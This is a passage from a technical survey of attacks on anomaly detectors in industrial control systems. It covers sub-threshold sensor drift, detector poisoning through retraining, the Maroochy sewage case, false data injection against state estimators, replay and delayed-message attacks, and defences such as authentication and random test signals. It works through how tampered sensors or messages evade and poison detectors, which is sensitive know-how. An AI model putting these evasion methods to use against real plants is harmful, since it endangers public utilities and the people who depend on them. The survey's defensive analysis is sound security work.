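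Kravchik and Shabtai also cite an earlier, opposite result. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) brought a simulated chemical reactor to a dangerous pressure with false readings that two trained detectors accepted as normal. That attacker also fitted the malicious-sensor model. Both results can be right, because a plant's protection depends on how tightly its physics links the signals the detector monitors.

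Real plants may also be harder to monitor than SWaT. When Kravchik and Shabtai ran their detectors on data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed with irregular demand and some faulty or noisy sensors, the best F1 score was 0.750, compared with 0.879 on SWaT. They did not repeat the evasion test on WADI.

The 2.87 figure is therefore not a suitable estimate of how many sensors a contractor would need to tamper with, because it assumes an attacker who can deceive the detector without affecting the PLC. The number is probably higher under the malicious-sensor model, and some attacks may be impossible, but the SWaT data alone are not enough to determine it.

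### Tests since 2025

The main evasion results are from 2019, and the attack data is from December 2015. Detectors have changed considerably since then, but tests against adaptive attackers have progressed less. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, published in October 2026, still uses Zizzo's and Erba's experiments as its examples of hiding an attack from detectors that model a physical process. Its own attack requires a different kind of access because it changes when messages arrive without changing their values.

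*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) extends evasion to detectors that treat a plant's sensors as a network of linked points. *IstGPT* (2026) presents a detector built on a large language model. Its threat model includes an intruder on the plant's network and an on-site attacker with physical access to the equipment, neither of whom knows the plant's configuration in detail. Both shift values by a fixed margin without trying to match the detector's predictions, so good results against them would be weak evidence that the detector can withstand a white-box attacker.

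Mustafa and colleagues trained classifiers on altered attack records to improve detection, and reported 95 per cent accuracy on SWaT's attack data. About 88 per cent of the records in that data are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 88 per cent accurate. They also produced the altered records from the same attack data they later tested on, which probably inflates the score. They did not measure how many sensors an attacker would need to control.

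A high score on ordinary test data also doesn't guarantee that a detector will withstand tampering during training, as *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found for eleven detectors on SWaT.

### Drift below the threshold

An attacker doesn't always need a neural network to find a false reading that works. Suppose a tank's level is steady and the detector expects each reading to equal the last one, with one reading a second and an alarm at differences above 5 millimetres:

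r = x(t) − x(t−1), with an alarm whenever |r| > 5 mm.

A tampered sensor adds another 4 millimetres to its reading every second. The detector bases each prediction on the previous false reading, so its predictions rise with the falsification and the residual stays at 4 millimetres, too small to trigger the alarm. After 250 seconds the reading is a metre too high.

A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total of the residuals. It subtracts a small allowance k from each one, so that normal fluctuations do not build up, and raises an alarm when the total S exceeds a limit h:

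S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r − k), with an alarm whenever S(t) > h.

A second total with the sign of r reversed detects falling readings. With k at 1 millimetre and h at 20, the drift of 4 millimetres per second adds 3 to the total each second. The total reaches 21 after seven seconds and sets off the alarm, when the reading is only 28 millimetres wrong.

The detector still misses slower drift. A sensor that adds 1 millimetre a second contributes nothing to the total, because the allowance cancels it. To avoid the alarm for n seconds, an attacker has to keep the total error at or below kn + h, which here is n + 20 millimetres, or 62 centimetres after ten minutes.

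Zizzo and colleagues' detector added up only the last ten residuals, after subtracting the normal average and one standard deviation from each. Because such a short window drops older residuals, a tampered reading can drift faster without being detected. The table uses the tank's numbers, with the same allowance and limit for both sums.

| Test | Fastest steady drift without an alarm | Time until the report is 1 metre wrong |
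|---|---|---|
| Each reading on its own | 5 mm a second | 200 seconds |
| Sum over the last 10 seconds | 3 mm a second | about 333 seconds |
| Running sum with no window | 1 mm a second | 1,000 seconds |

A smaller allowance would slow the attacker further but also cause false alarms. In normal operation, the tank level in the first section rose by half a millimetre a second. With an allowance of a quarter of a millimetre, a detector that expected a steady level would raise an alarm within a minute and a half of ordinary filling. A detector that also reads the flow meters can predict the rise and subtract it, so it can use a smaller allowance. Better predictions therefore slow the attacker, even if they cannot stop the drift completely.

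The flow meters also allow a simple check based on the size of that tank. A rise of 4 millimetres a second would take 40 litres a second, twice the tank's inflow, so the check would reject the reading at once. An attacker who altered only the level sensor would therefore have to keep the drift physically possible. A second level sensor would also reveal the error, unless the attacker could tamper with both.

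Some detectors raise an alarm only if the residual stays above the threshold for a set time. Kravchik and Shabtai used such a rule in 2019 to prevent false alarms from brief spikes. This rule does not help detect slow drift, because the residual never exceeds the threshold. Slow drift also looks much like sensor ageing, and a detector that retrains on recent readings may learn to treat it as normal.

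### Recognising a sensor by its noise

A false value can be plausible and still lack the small random errors, or noise, of the sensor that supposedly sent it. *NoiSense* uses this noise as a fingerprint, because tiny manufacturing imperfections make it differ even between sensors of the same model.

Ahmed and colleagues recorded a level sensor's fingerprint while no water was flowing in or out of the tank, so that any remaining variation in the readings came mostly from the sensor. They divided the readings into blocks, typically of 120 readings taken one second apart, and calculated eight statistics for each block, including its spread and its main frequencies. They then trained a classifier to identify which sensor had produced a block. For flow meters, they recorded the variation while a pump kept the flow constant.

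The tests covered 44 sensors, 21 from two water testbeds and 23 cheap ultrasonic ones. Accuracy in telling sensors apart was 90 per cent for SWaT's three ultrasonic level sensors, 96 per cent for its four flow meters and 99 per cent for two radar level sensors at the other testbed. The result of about 96 per cent for 20 of the cheap sensors is arguably the best, since telling 20 sensors apart is harder than telling two apart. The fingerprints of SWaT's level sensors remained usable over six months.

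These rates may be too low for a control room. A detector that tested one sensor every two minutes and got one test in ten wrong would produce about three wrong results an hour. Also, if the supervisory system polls the PLC only once a minute, collecting 120 readings takes two hours, and a fingerprint recorded at one reading a second may not apply. The check therefore belongs in or near the PLC, where Ahmed and colleagues suggest adding the code.

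Fingerprinting should work best against an attacker who replaces a sensor, swaps two sensors or blocks one so that it reports a constant value. In laboratory tests, it was also more than 99 per cent accurate at detecting a second ultrasonic transmitter that sent false echoes. Ahmed and colleagues offer a proof that such an attack changes the signal-to-noise ratio, but it doesn't establish that a classifier will detect every change, however small.

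Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that two kinds of attacker can get past the fingerprint. One replays genuine readings, which already contain the right noise. The other learns the sensor's noise pattern and adds it to false values before sending them to the PLC. Someone who stole a historian archive with one reading per second could learn that pattern without visiting the plant. Recalibration may also get past the fingerprint. Ahmed and colleagues expect physical tampering to alter the noise, but a contractor who keeps the original sensor and adds a constant offset in its software would probably leave most of the noise unchanged.

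The proposed defence against replay and imitation is to challenge the level sensor at random times. A small transmitter, perhaps on a buoy in the tank, would briefly send the sensor an echo very close to the true one, which would change the noise in the readings but hardly affect the level. Replayed readings would not show this change. An attacker imitating the noise would need about a minute to recognise the new pattern, and that delay would reveal the attack. However, the method deliberately feeds slightly false readings into a working control loop. The transmitter also has to be in the trusted base, though a contractor who services the level sensor could probably reach it too.

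## Tampered sensors that corrupt a detector as it retrains

If a detector retrains on recent readings, an attacker can also hide a tampered sensor's false readings by poisoning the training data. False readings small enough to pass the current detector enter that data, and the retrained detector then accepts slightly larger ones. After enough rounds, it may accept the reading the attacker wanted from the start. Poisoning should appeal most to an attacker whose false readings also reach the PLC, since that attacker often can't cause damage while staying below the detector's original threshold.

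### Why plants retrain their detectors

Pumps wear, filters clog, water gets colder in winter and managers change set points, so a detector that never retrains will eventually raise alarms about a healthy plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo and colleagues compared two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. They found that the signals had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless. Retraining on newer data solved the problem.

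In a typical retraining loop, the detector checks each new reading, and readings that raise no alarm go into a pool of training data. At set intervals, a program retrains the model on that pool, usually mixed with older data, and the new model replaces the old one.

An attacker who tampers with a sensor doesn't have to break into the training computer, because the plant's own cable delivers the false readings to it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe an attacker who can add data but cannot change stored data. Every sensor is designed to add data, so a tampered one gives the attacker this ability. Unlike someone who plants a backdoor before delivery, the attacker needs no access to the model file, though a stolen copy would help.

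### A detector that follows its readings

A very simple detector shows how fast this can go. It accepts any reading within 3 units of a centre c, and each day it moves the centre a tenth of the way towards that day's average reading x:

new c = c + (x − c) / 10.

An attacker who controls the sensor sets every reading x to c + 3, the upper edge of the accepted range. The centre then moves 0.3 units a day, or 15 units in 50 days, without setting off an alarm. The detector now accepts readings between 12 and 18 units above the original centre, although at the start it would have rejected anything more than 3 units above. A true reading would now set off the alarm, so the attacker has to keep falsifying readings.

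Kloft and Laskov proved that no attacker can move such a centre faster. If the detector's memory is equivalent to n readings, i false readings can move the centre by at most i/n times the accepted distance. Here, with 50 false readings, a memory of 10 readings and an accepted distance of 3, the limit is 50/10 × 3 = 15.

Kloft and Laskov also found a limit for an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the data. Genuine readings pull the centre back, so on average it moves at most ν/(1 − ν) times the accepted distance. An attacker who falsified the readings one day in four would shift the centre by at most a third of that distance on average, even after years. The proof assumes that the detector continues to accept the genuine readings. In the web traffic they studied, an attacker would have needed to supply about 5 to 15 per cent of the traffic to succeed, depending on the attack. The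 limit does little to protect a plant from a replaced sensor, because that sensor supplies all of its own readings.

### The first study: hard to poison

Two studies from 2020 tested whether the same attack works on neural networks. Both used the malicious-sensor model and assumed a white-box attacker who also knows when the detector retrains. The detectors were autoencoders, networks that compress a set of readings into a smaller code and then try to reconstruct the readings from it. The residual is the difference between the original readings and the reconstruction.

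In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai used two methods to find a series of false readings that would train the detector to accept a chosen attack. The simpler one, interpolation, tries a sequence partway between normal operation and the attack. If the sequence raises an alarm, the program takes a smaller step. If not, it retrains the detector on the sequence and steps forward from there. The other method, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training process backwards to calculate how a small change in the false readings would alter the retrained model's response to the attack. With either method, the retrained detector must still accept normal data, since a burst of false alarms would expose the attacker.

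The researchers tried both methods on artificial waves and on ten attacks from the SWaT water-treatment data. In most of the ten, the false value was so far outside the sensor's normal range that they had to shrink the attack before poisoning could work. Four of the reduced attacks got past the detector, including one that was already below the threshold and needed no poisoning. Attack 36, for example, had an original size of 1.213, on a scale where the sensor's normal range is 1, and succeeded only when reduced to 0.41.

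Small changes to the detector stopped even these successful attacks. Adding two related signals to the two it already monitored stopped three, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth.

Kravchik and Shabtai think the physics of the plant protects the detector, because a tank's level, its inflow and its pump's state are so closely linked that a model can't learn to accept a false level without also misjudging normal data. Their network was also small, so they argue that an attacker could distort few of its parameters without affecting everything else. They conclude that attackers cannot easily manipulate such detectors.

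### The second study: easier than it seemed

Ten months later, the same two researchers and Battista Biggio reported less reassuring results in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They tested seven SWaT attacks, all on water-level sensors, against detectors that examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time, which gave 28 combinations. Poisoning by interpolation succeeded in 25 of them, and poisoning by back-gradient optimisation in 20. The false level differed from the true one by 83 to 100 per cent of the sensor's normal range.

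The results contradict part of the first study. In February, a detector that monitored a tank's level, inflow, inlet valve and pump resisted attacks 33 and 36 even at a quarter of the sensor's range, but in December, a detector with the same four signals and threshold failed against both at full range. Therefore, adding a few related signals is not a reliable defence.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers built the attacks. The first study used the recorded attacks without knowing the true water levels, so the program had to start from a guess. The second applied the same falsifications to clean data, which gave the researchers the true level at every moment and an easier path from normal readings to false ones. Neither study tests this explanation. A real attacker with access to the sensor would know the true level, so the second set-up is more realistic in this respect.

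The number of poisoned sequences matters as much as the success rate, because the detector retrained after each one. Interpolation needed between 1 and 11 sequences against detectors that examined two readings at a time. Against those that examined 30, it needed between 5 and 39, and one attack failed. If a plant retrained every month, an attack that needed one sequence would be ready after the next retraining, while one that needed 39 would take more than three years, and normal changes in the plant might undo it first.

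### What the recorded data leave out

The 25 successes don't show how often poisoning would work in a running plant, because both studies used recorded data, in which the plant could not respond to the false readings. If a tampered sensor in a running plant reported a rising tank level for weeks, the PLC would keep draining the tank, and the other sensors would show the result. The poisoning might then cause the damage too early or expose the attacker.

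*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to a simulated chemical plant that reacts to the false data. Adapting the interpolation method to this plant required two extra neural networks, and the paper reports that the test showed how hard it is to poison a process under active control.

An air gap also makes the attack harder, though less so for an insider. The 2020 search methods were too slow to use in real time, so an attacker would have to prepare the false readings in advance from a stolen copy of the model, and that copy goes out of date each time the plant retrains.

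### Attack records in the archive

Researchers have tested poisoning of industrial detectors much less than evasion. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) changes most of the assumptions of the earlier work. In its threat model, records of attacks end up in the archive as normal operation, through tampering or a mistake such as a missing label, and the plant later trains a new detector on that archive. The attacker doesn't control a sensor during operation or know the model's weights, and the false data isn't designed to have the greatest effect.

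The damage was still severe for some of the eleven detectors. The researchers added attack records equal to 1 per cent of the normal training data, or about 2,800 records (46 minutes of readings) for most detectors. The F1 scores of three detectors that compare each record with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. An autoencoder that examines 30 consecutive records had the best score on clean data, 0.881, but its score fell to about 0.44.

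The scores of some simpler methods fell very little. Principal component analysis, which finds linear relationships between signals, scored 0.813 on clean data, and its score never fell by more than 0.045, even when the added records equalled 10 per cent of the training data. Operators who don't trust their archived data could reasonably accept the lower starting score in exchange for the smaller loss.

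The design of the test probably exaggerates the largest drops. For most detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so an attack record in the training data could have been logged one second before one in the test data. The attack records added to the 30-record autoencoder's training data also seem to have come partly from the period used to test it. The results are therefore best read as a warning about repeated attacks. If an intruder's trial run is archived as normal operation, the next detector trained on that archive may ignore a real attack that looks the same.

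The study also added random noise to normal records, which had little effect. The researchers say that this result does not cover a tampered sensor that drifts steadily in one direction.

### Freezing the model or slowing it down

The simplest defence is to stop retraining. A frozen model cannot learn from false readings, but it becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Suppose wear raises the true readings in the earlier example by 2 units over a year. The frozen detector still accepts anything within 3 units of the old centre, so a healthy reading is now only 1 unit away from a false alarm. An attacker can also lower the reading by 5 units unnoticed, compared with 3 when the model was new. If staff widen the accepted range to 5 units to stop the false alarms, the attacker can lower it by 7.

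Other rules fall between freezing the model and following every reading. The table compares four of them for the same detector, assuming the attacker controls all the readings. The last column shows how long the detector takes to adjust halfway to a genuine change of 2 units.

| Retraining rule | Movement of the centre after 50 days of tampering | Time to follow half of a genuine change |
|---|---|---|
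| Move a tenth of the way each day | 15 units | 7 days |
| The same, but hold new data for 30 days first | about 2.6 units | 37 days |
| Average all data ever collected, starting with 10 days | at most 5.4 units | 10 days, and longer as the archive grows |
| Never retrain | 0 | never |

The third row uses another result from Kloft and Laskov. If the detector never discards old data, each new reading has less effect on the centre as data accumulates, and the attacker would need about four years to move the centre 15 units. But if the detector already had a year of data, its centre would also need a year to move halfway to a new normal level.

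A 30-day hold alone doesn't stop the attack, because the centre would still move 15 units in a little over 200 days. The hold mainly gives staff a month to discover that the sensor is wrong. They could measure the tank by hand once a month and release the held readings for training only if the readings match the measurement. If they don't match, staff delete the readings and the model is unaffected.

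Kloft and Laskov suggest a shorter hold, such as 24 hours, to estimate the false alarm rate. If the rate is too high, the system stops retraining and loads an earlier, safe version of the model. This works when genuine readings continue to arrive and the shifted detector rejects them. A sensor under the attacker's full control sends no genuine readings, so any warning would have to come from other sensors.

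The second 2020 study tested three changes to the detector itself. A lower threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps, and on SWaT the researchers could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. A noisier plant might not allow so large a reduction. Examining more readings at a time also slowed the attacker, but it lowered the F1 score from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The third change was to run two detectors side by side, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22. In a test on artificial data, the attack still succeeded against the pair, but it needed 62 poisoned sequences, compared with 8 against the first detector alone and 5 against the second.

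Fixed limits are easy to add. The autoencoder in that study could not produce a value above a set maximum, however long the poisoning lasted. Engineers can likewise keep the centre within a fixed range, as long as someone updates the range when the plant actually changes.

### Checking each new model

A frozen model is more useful as a reference than as the plant's only detector. The plant keeps the version from commissioning, lets the working model retrain, and calls an engineer when the two differ by more than a set amount. With a limit of 4 units, the attack in the example would trigger a review on day 14. A large seasonal change would also trigger a review, so the engineer has to find out which it is. The reference also depends on the quality of the data from commissioning.

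Staff can also run each new model on a recording from a period they trust. In the example, a stored reading from the original centre would set off an alarm on day 11. A neural network is harder to check this way because it can learn to accept both the false readings and the old normal ones. In both 2020 studies, the poisoned detector already had to accept clean data, so the 25 successes would have passed such a test. The recording should therefore include simulated attacks that the new model has to detect, though staff may not think of the one the attacker has planned. They also need recordings from each season and operating mode, stored where nobody can alter them through the historian.

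If only readings without alarms enter the training pool, the detector can't learn a sudden change of set point, because the new readings all raise alarms. An engineer has to confirm the change and add the new readings to the pool. For gradual changes, approval helps only if the engineer sees the total movement since commissioning. A daily step of 0.3 units looks like ordinary wear, so an engineer who compares each model only with the previous one could approve all 50 steps. Reviewing 50 sensors every day is also unrealistic, so a plant that relies on approval should retrain monthly or less often.

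None of these checks proves that a reading is true. A second sensor may not prove it either because, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, redundant sensors share a location, physical protection and often a supplier. The monthly manual measurement is a better test if someone other than the sensor's contractor takes it.

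## Altered messages between sensors, controllers and operators

An attacker can falsify a sensor's readings without touching the sensor by altering the messages that carry them. Messages also carry commands, so the same attacker may be able to stop a pump or silence an alarm. In the best-known early case, in Queensland, Australia, in 2000, a contractor's former engineer interfered with a sewage system by radio. The system had no air gap, since anyone with the right radio could reach it, and published accounts mention no machine learning model. The case is still relevant because the equipment accepted any message with a valid station number.

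### The Maroochy sewage system

Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, reconstruct the attack on Maroochy Shire Council's sewage system largely from court records. The council ran 142 pumping stations. A small computer at each station received instructions from a control centre to start and stop the pumps, and sent back alarms, over analogue two-way radio. Vitek Boden supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The council refused him a job in January 2000. Soon afterwards, pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it.

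Boden drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and a pumping-station computer belonging to his former employer. He could use the contractor's configuration software to give this computer any station's number, and the network then treated its messages as coming from that station. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the messages used either DNP3 or Modbus, two common industrial protocols.

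Staff first blamed the installation and reinstalled the software, but the pump settings kept changing. The system kept no log of its messages at the time, so an investigator from Hunter Watertech began recording the radio traffic and traced the false messages to station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then renumbered the real station as 3, so any further message from "14" had to be false. On 16 March he blocked those messages for a while, but the intruder briefly shut the investigator's computer out of the network and began using number 1 instead.

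On 23 April someone disabled the alarms at four stations using identification number 4. Police stopped Boden's car about an hour later and found the stolen computer set to that number. By then an overflow had released 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that the council lost 176,000 Australian dollars and the contractor more than 500,000. The court record at Queensland Judgments (2002) lists guilty verdicts on 30 counts and a two-year sentence.

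It is less clear which of the early faults Boden caused. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first faults to late January, and Abrams and Weiss date them to 9 February, but the computer offences the court convicted him of began around 28 February. Even before the attack, the new system had up to three or four faults a day. An anomaly detector trained in those months would have had little normal operation to learn from.

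At trial, Boden pointed to identical messages that had come from three different numbers on the same day, and argued that a malfunction or staff mistake could have produced messages like those in the charges. Engineers testified that maintenance workers repairing the damage had sent two of the three. The log alone could not settle the matter, because it recorded the number each sender had claimed but no proof of who the sender was.

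### Three links

A reading passes over up to three links before it reaches an operator or a model, and what an attacker can do depends on which link they control. The sensor often connects to the PLC by a single cable. In larger plants, many sensors and actuators connect instead to a remote input and output unit, a box near the machinery that exchanges readings and commands with the PLC over a network. The last link runs from the PLC to the supervisory system.

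| Link | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor to controller | The readings on that cable | Those readings | The PLC and everything above it |
| Controller to remote unit | All readings and commands that pass through the unit | Readings, commands and their timing | The PLC, the valves and pumps, and everything above |
| Controller to supervisory system | All values that the PLC reports, and operators' commands | Reported values, alarms and set points | Operators, the historian and any model; the PLC only if the attacker changes commands |

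Controlling the first link gives an attacker much the same power as tampering with the sensor. The second is the most dangerous, because the attacker can send a valve one command while the PLC's records show another. Boden attacked the third, where he could send commands to stations and hide their alarms. When he shut the investigator out, the investigator lost both his view of the system and his control over it. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the two losses separately. A data diode between the plant and the office protects none of these links, because all three are on the plant's side of it.

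Many industrial protocols do not authenticate messages, so the receiver cannot check who sent them. *No Need to Know Physics* gives two reasons: new equipment has to work with old, and the devices have little computing power to spare. When engineers designed the older protocols, a control network was often one cable inside a locked building, and random electrical noise was the most likely cause of a corrupted message. A Modbus message sent over such a cable therefore ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. The receiver can use it to detect accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum.

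### False data that fits the equations

Even without authentication, the receiver can check whether the readings agree with one another. Electricity grid operators have long relied on this. A grid has more meters than unknown quantities, and a program called a state estimator finds the values that best fit all the readings. A large gap between the readings and the fitted values suggests a bad meter. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) identified a class of attack that exploits the grid's configuration to get past this check and put arbitrary errors into some of the estimated values.

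The simplest version uses linear equations:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown values, z the list of readings, and e the measurement noise. Each row of the matrix H describes how one meter's reading depends on the unknowns. The estimator chooses the x̂ that makes the squared residuals smallest, which gives

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz, with residual r = z − Hx̂.

An attacker can pick an error c and add a = Hc to the readings. The false readings are then Hx + e + Hc = H(x + c) + e, which is what the meters would have given, with the same noise, if the true values had been x + c. The estimator therefore returns x̂ + c. The residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as without the attack, so no threshold on the residual can reveal the attack.

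In a small example, three noiseless meters measure two unknowns with true values 5 and 3. Meter 1 measures the first unknown, meter 2 the second and meter 3 their difference, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). To raise the first estimate by 1, the attacker chooses c = (1, 0), which gives a = (1, 0, 1).

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
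| Meters 1 and 3 raised by 1 | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Meter 1 alone raised by 1 | 6, 3, 2 | 5⅔, 3⅓ | ⅓, −⅓, −⅓ |

Altering meter 1 alone produces only small residuals because the estimator spreads the contradiction over all three meters. An error of 1 unit leaves a residual of one-third of a unit at each meter. If normal noise had required a threshold of half a unit per meter, this cruder attack would also have succeeded, and the first estimate would have been wrong by two-thirds of a unit.

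The owner can also use the equations to choose which meters to protect. The entry of Hc for any meter that the attacker cannot alter has to be zero. In the example, any c that leaves two of the three meters unchanged is zero, so an attacker has to alter at least two meters for a perfectly hidden attack. The owner can prevent such an attack by securing any two. In a larger system, the owner has to secure as many meters as there are unknowns, and those meters have to be enough to determine all the unknowns without the others.

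Keeping H secret is a weaker defence. Normal readings rise and fall together in the ways H allows, so an attacker with a long enough historian record can estimate those patterns without a plan of the plant. A detector based on principal component analysis learns such linear patterns too, so it misses the same attacks if it measures only how far readings depart from those patterns.

Real processes limit the attacker in ways this calculation leaves out. The estimator treats each moment separately, but the water level in a tank cannot rise a metre in a second. A detector that also predicts the next reading from the last few will flag a sudden c, so the attacker has to introduce the error slowly. Many grid and plant equations are also non-linear, so false data calculated from a linear approximation can leave some residual.

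### Replayed and constant readings

Attackers on the third link may not need to calculate anything. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Alessandro Erba and Nils Ole Tippenhauer tested four published detectors against an attacker who knows neither the plant's physics nor the detector's threshold. The attacker first listens to normal traffic, then, during the physical attack, replaces the readings sent from the PLC to the detector with one of three kinds of false data: a replay of earlier readings, each sensor's average value repeated, or random values with the right average and spread.

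The table shows each detector's recall, the share of attack records it flags. The first row uses data from the SWaT testbed, the next two use a simulated water-distribution network, and the last uses a simulator of SWaT.

| Detector | Undisguised attack | Replay | Constant values | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one sensor's recent history with normal patterns | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
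| Predicts one sensor and adds up the residuals | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Checks rules learned from 43 sensor and actuator signals | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.49 |
| Compares three sensors at two moments | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A full replay unsurprisingly defeated all four, since its values were genuine, as in Stuxnet's replay. The success of constant values is more worrying. The rule-based detector mostly checks what should happen when something in the plant changes, so few rules applied when frozen readings made it look as if nothing was changing. Random values did worse because they varied too much, but halving their spread got them past the second detector.

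The last detector resisted everything except replay because it compared the sensors with one another and with their own values 100 time steps apart. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without either comparison, constant values reduced its recall to zero. A designer therefore has reason to include both comparisons, even though the simpler versions scored just as well on undisguised attacks.

Restricting the attacker to some of the readings helped Zizzo and colleagues' three-sensor detector far more than the rule-based one, probably because the rule-based detector depended on a few signals for most of its alarms. The three-sensor detector's recall was still 0.96 when the attacker replayed one sensor and 0.77 with two. The rule-based detector's recall was 0.44 when the attacker replayed two of the 43 signals, but fell to about 0.01 with four, which came from at most three of the network's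 nine PLCs. An owner can't assume that a plant's detector will catch an attacker with access to three of nine PLCs unless someone has tested that detector in this way.

These figures probably overstate how easily a good detector would fail. Two of the four detectors missed more than half of the undisguised attacks. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild those two from published descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT. They note that a human operator would easily spot the false data. A basic check for readings that stay exactly constant while pumps run would have caught the most effective of the simple attacks.

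### Delayed messages and *Baiting AI*

An attacker can also do damage by delaying messages without changing their values. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) places the attacker on the second link, between the PLC and the remote input and output unit, where the attacker can read the level measurements going to the PLC and the commands going to the filling and discharge valves. The attacker briefly holds back some of these messages. A filling valve that closes late lets in too much liquid, the PLC corrects the error, and the valves operate more often than they should.

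The attack uses two neural networks. The scheduler determines when to delay messages and for how long, and the disturber selects which messages to delay. Pasikhani and colleagues trained both by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward rose with the disturbance to the process and fell with the likelihood of detection. The researchers trained the networks in a simulation that included neural-network detectors, then tested them against newly trained detectors on a physical rig with a Siemens PLC, two storage tanks and a mixing tank.

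Cautious delays put the process 3 per cent off its set points over 100 runs, and more aggressive ones put it 9 per cent off. In the setting the researchers used for their main experiments, the cautious attack increased operating cycles by about 8 per cent and cut throughput by about 4 per cent. The extra cycles are an indirect measure of wear, which a plant might not notice in its repair bills for months.

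How well the attack stayed hidden depended on what the attacker knew. Five types of detector had recall between 0.84 and 0.99 against random delays. Against the cautious trained attack, their recall was about 0.70 with a black-box attacker, between 0.28 and 0.37 with a grey-box attacker, and at most 0.001 with a white-box attacker. The near-total evasion that the paper emphasises therefore requires full knowledge of the detector. Operators of an isolated plant can't dismiss that case, because a thief may copy the model from the supplier. The attacker would also need a simulation of the plant that is good enough to train the attack in.

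The black-box result is hard to interpret. Only about half of the records the detectors flagged in that test were attacks. If the test data contained equal numbers of attack and normal records, the detectors also flagged about 68 per cent of the normal ones and could barely tell the two apart. Elsewhere the paper gives an average recall of 6.3 per cent for the same two-part attack, which matches neither the black-box figures nor the average over all three levels of knowledge. The direction of the results is credible, but the exact numbers need independent replication.

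Retraining the detectors on examples of the attack raised recall to only 0.05 to 0.07 in the worst case, the cautious white-box attack. The best combination of defences averaged 0.52 across the different attacks.

Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to transfer best to blending, dosing and filtration, where buffer tanks and ordinary variation mask small delays. Fast machinery and safety loops would be harder targets, because even a few milliseconds of delay could be noticeable. They leave out detectors that use physical side signals or fixed rules about the process, although they suggest a simple alarm that triggers when the lag between a command and its effect falls outside set limits. A recorder at the valve with its own cable would have to measure this lag, since the attacker could also delay the valve's replies to the PLC.

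### Authenticating messages

Renumbering station 14 gave the Maroochy investigator a crude test of who was sending, but it failed because the intruder could claim another station's number. Message authentication replaces the claimed number with proof that the sender holds a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and sends it with the message. The receiver, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Someone who alters a reading on the way cannot produce the matching tag without the key.

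An old message still has a valid tag, so the sender includes a counter, and the receiver rejects any message whose counter does not advance. This stops an attacker on the network from replaying a recording. Detecting delayed messages also requires a time stamp and a maximum age. The maximum has to allow for normal variation in network delay, and the attacker in *Baiting AI* could keep delays below it. Time stamps also need synchronised clocks, which are a weak point of isolated plants.

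Authentication might not have stopped Boden, because he had a genuine station computer. If all 142 stations had shared one key, that computer could have impersonated any of them. With a separate key for each station, it could have sent valid messages only as the station whose key it contained, and the council could have cancelled that key once it knew the computer was missing. The contractor's configuration software would have needed similar protection if it could load new keys.

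An authentication tag protects a message only between the two devices that hold the key, so malware inside a PLC would put valid tags on false readings. Tags also don't hide the readings, so an eavesdropper can still record normal traffic for later study unless the plant encrypts it.

Old controllers may lack the computing power to protect messages cryptographically, and a control loop with a cycle of a few milliseconds leaves little time for it. Staff on an isolated network also have to replace keys by hand, and a mistake can cut off a working pump. A plant that cannot protect every link should begin with the commands and readings that cross open ground by radio or cable, since these are the easiest for an outsider to reach.

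### Random test signals

A plant with old equipment can also look for replays by adding a small random signal to the controller's commands, as Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed in *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009). The process responds to the signal, so the response should appear in live readings but not in a replayed recording, which was made before the signal was sent.

Suppose that every minute the PLC in the invented water works, with its tank of 10 square metres, randomly sets the pump to deliver either 1 litre a second more than planned or 1 litre a second less. By the end of the minute, the level is 6 millimetres higher or lower than it would otherwise be. A detector with a record of these choices takes each minute's unexpected change in level, reverses its sign if the pump delivered less, and averages the results. The average is about 6 millimetres for genuine readings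 and about zero for replayed ones. If other disturbances typically move the level by 10 millimetres a minute, they hide this difference at first, but after 100 minutes the uncertainty in the average has fallen to about 1 millimetre.

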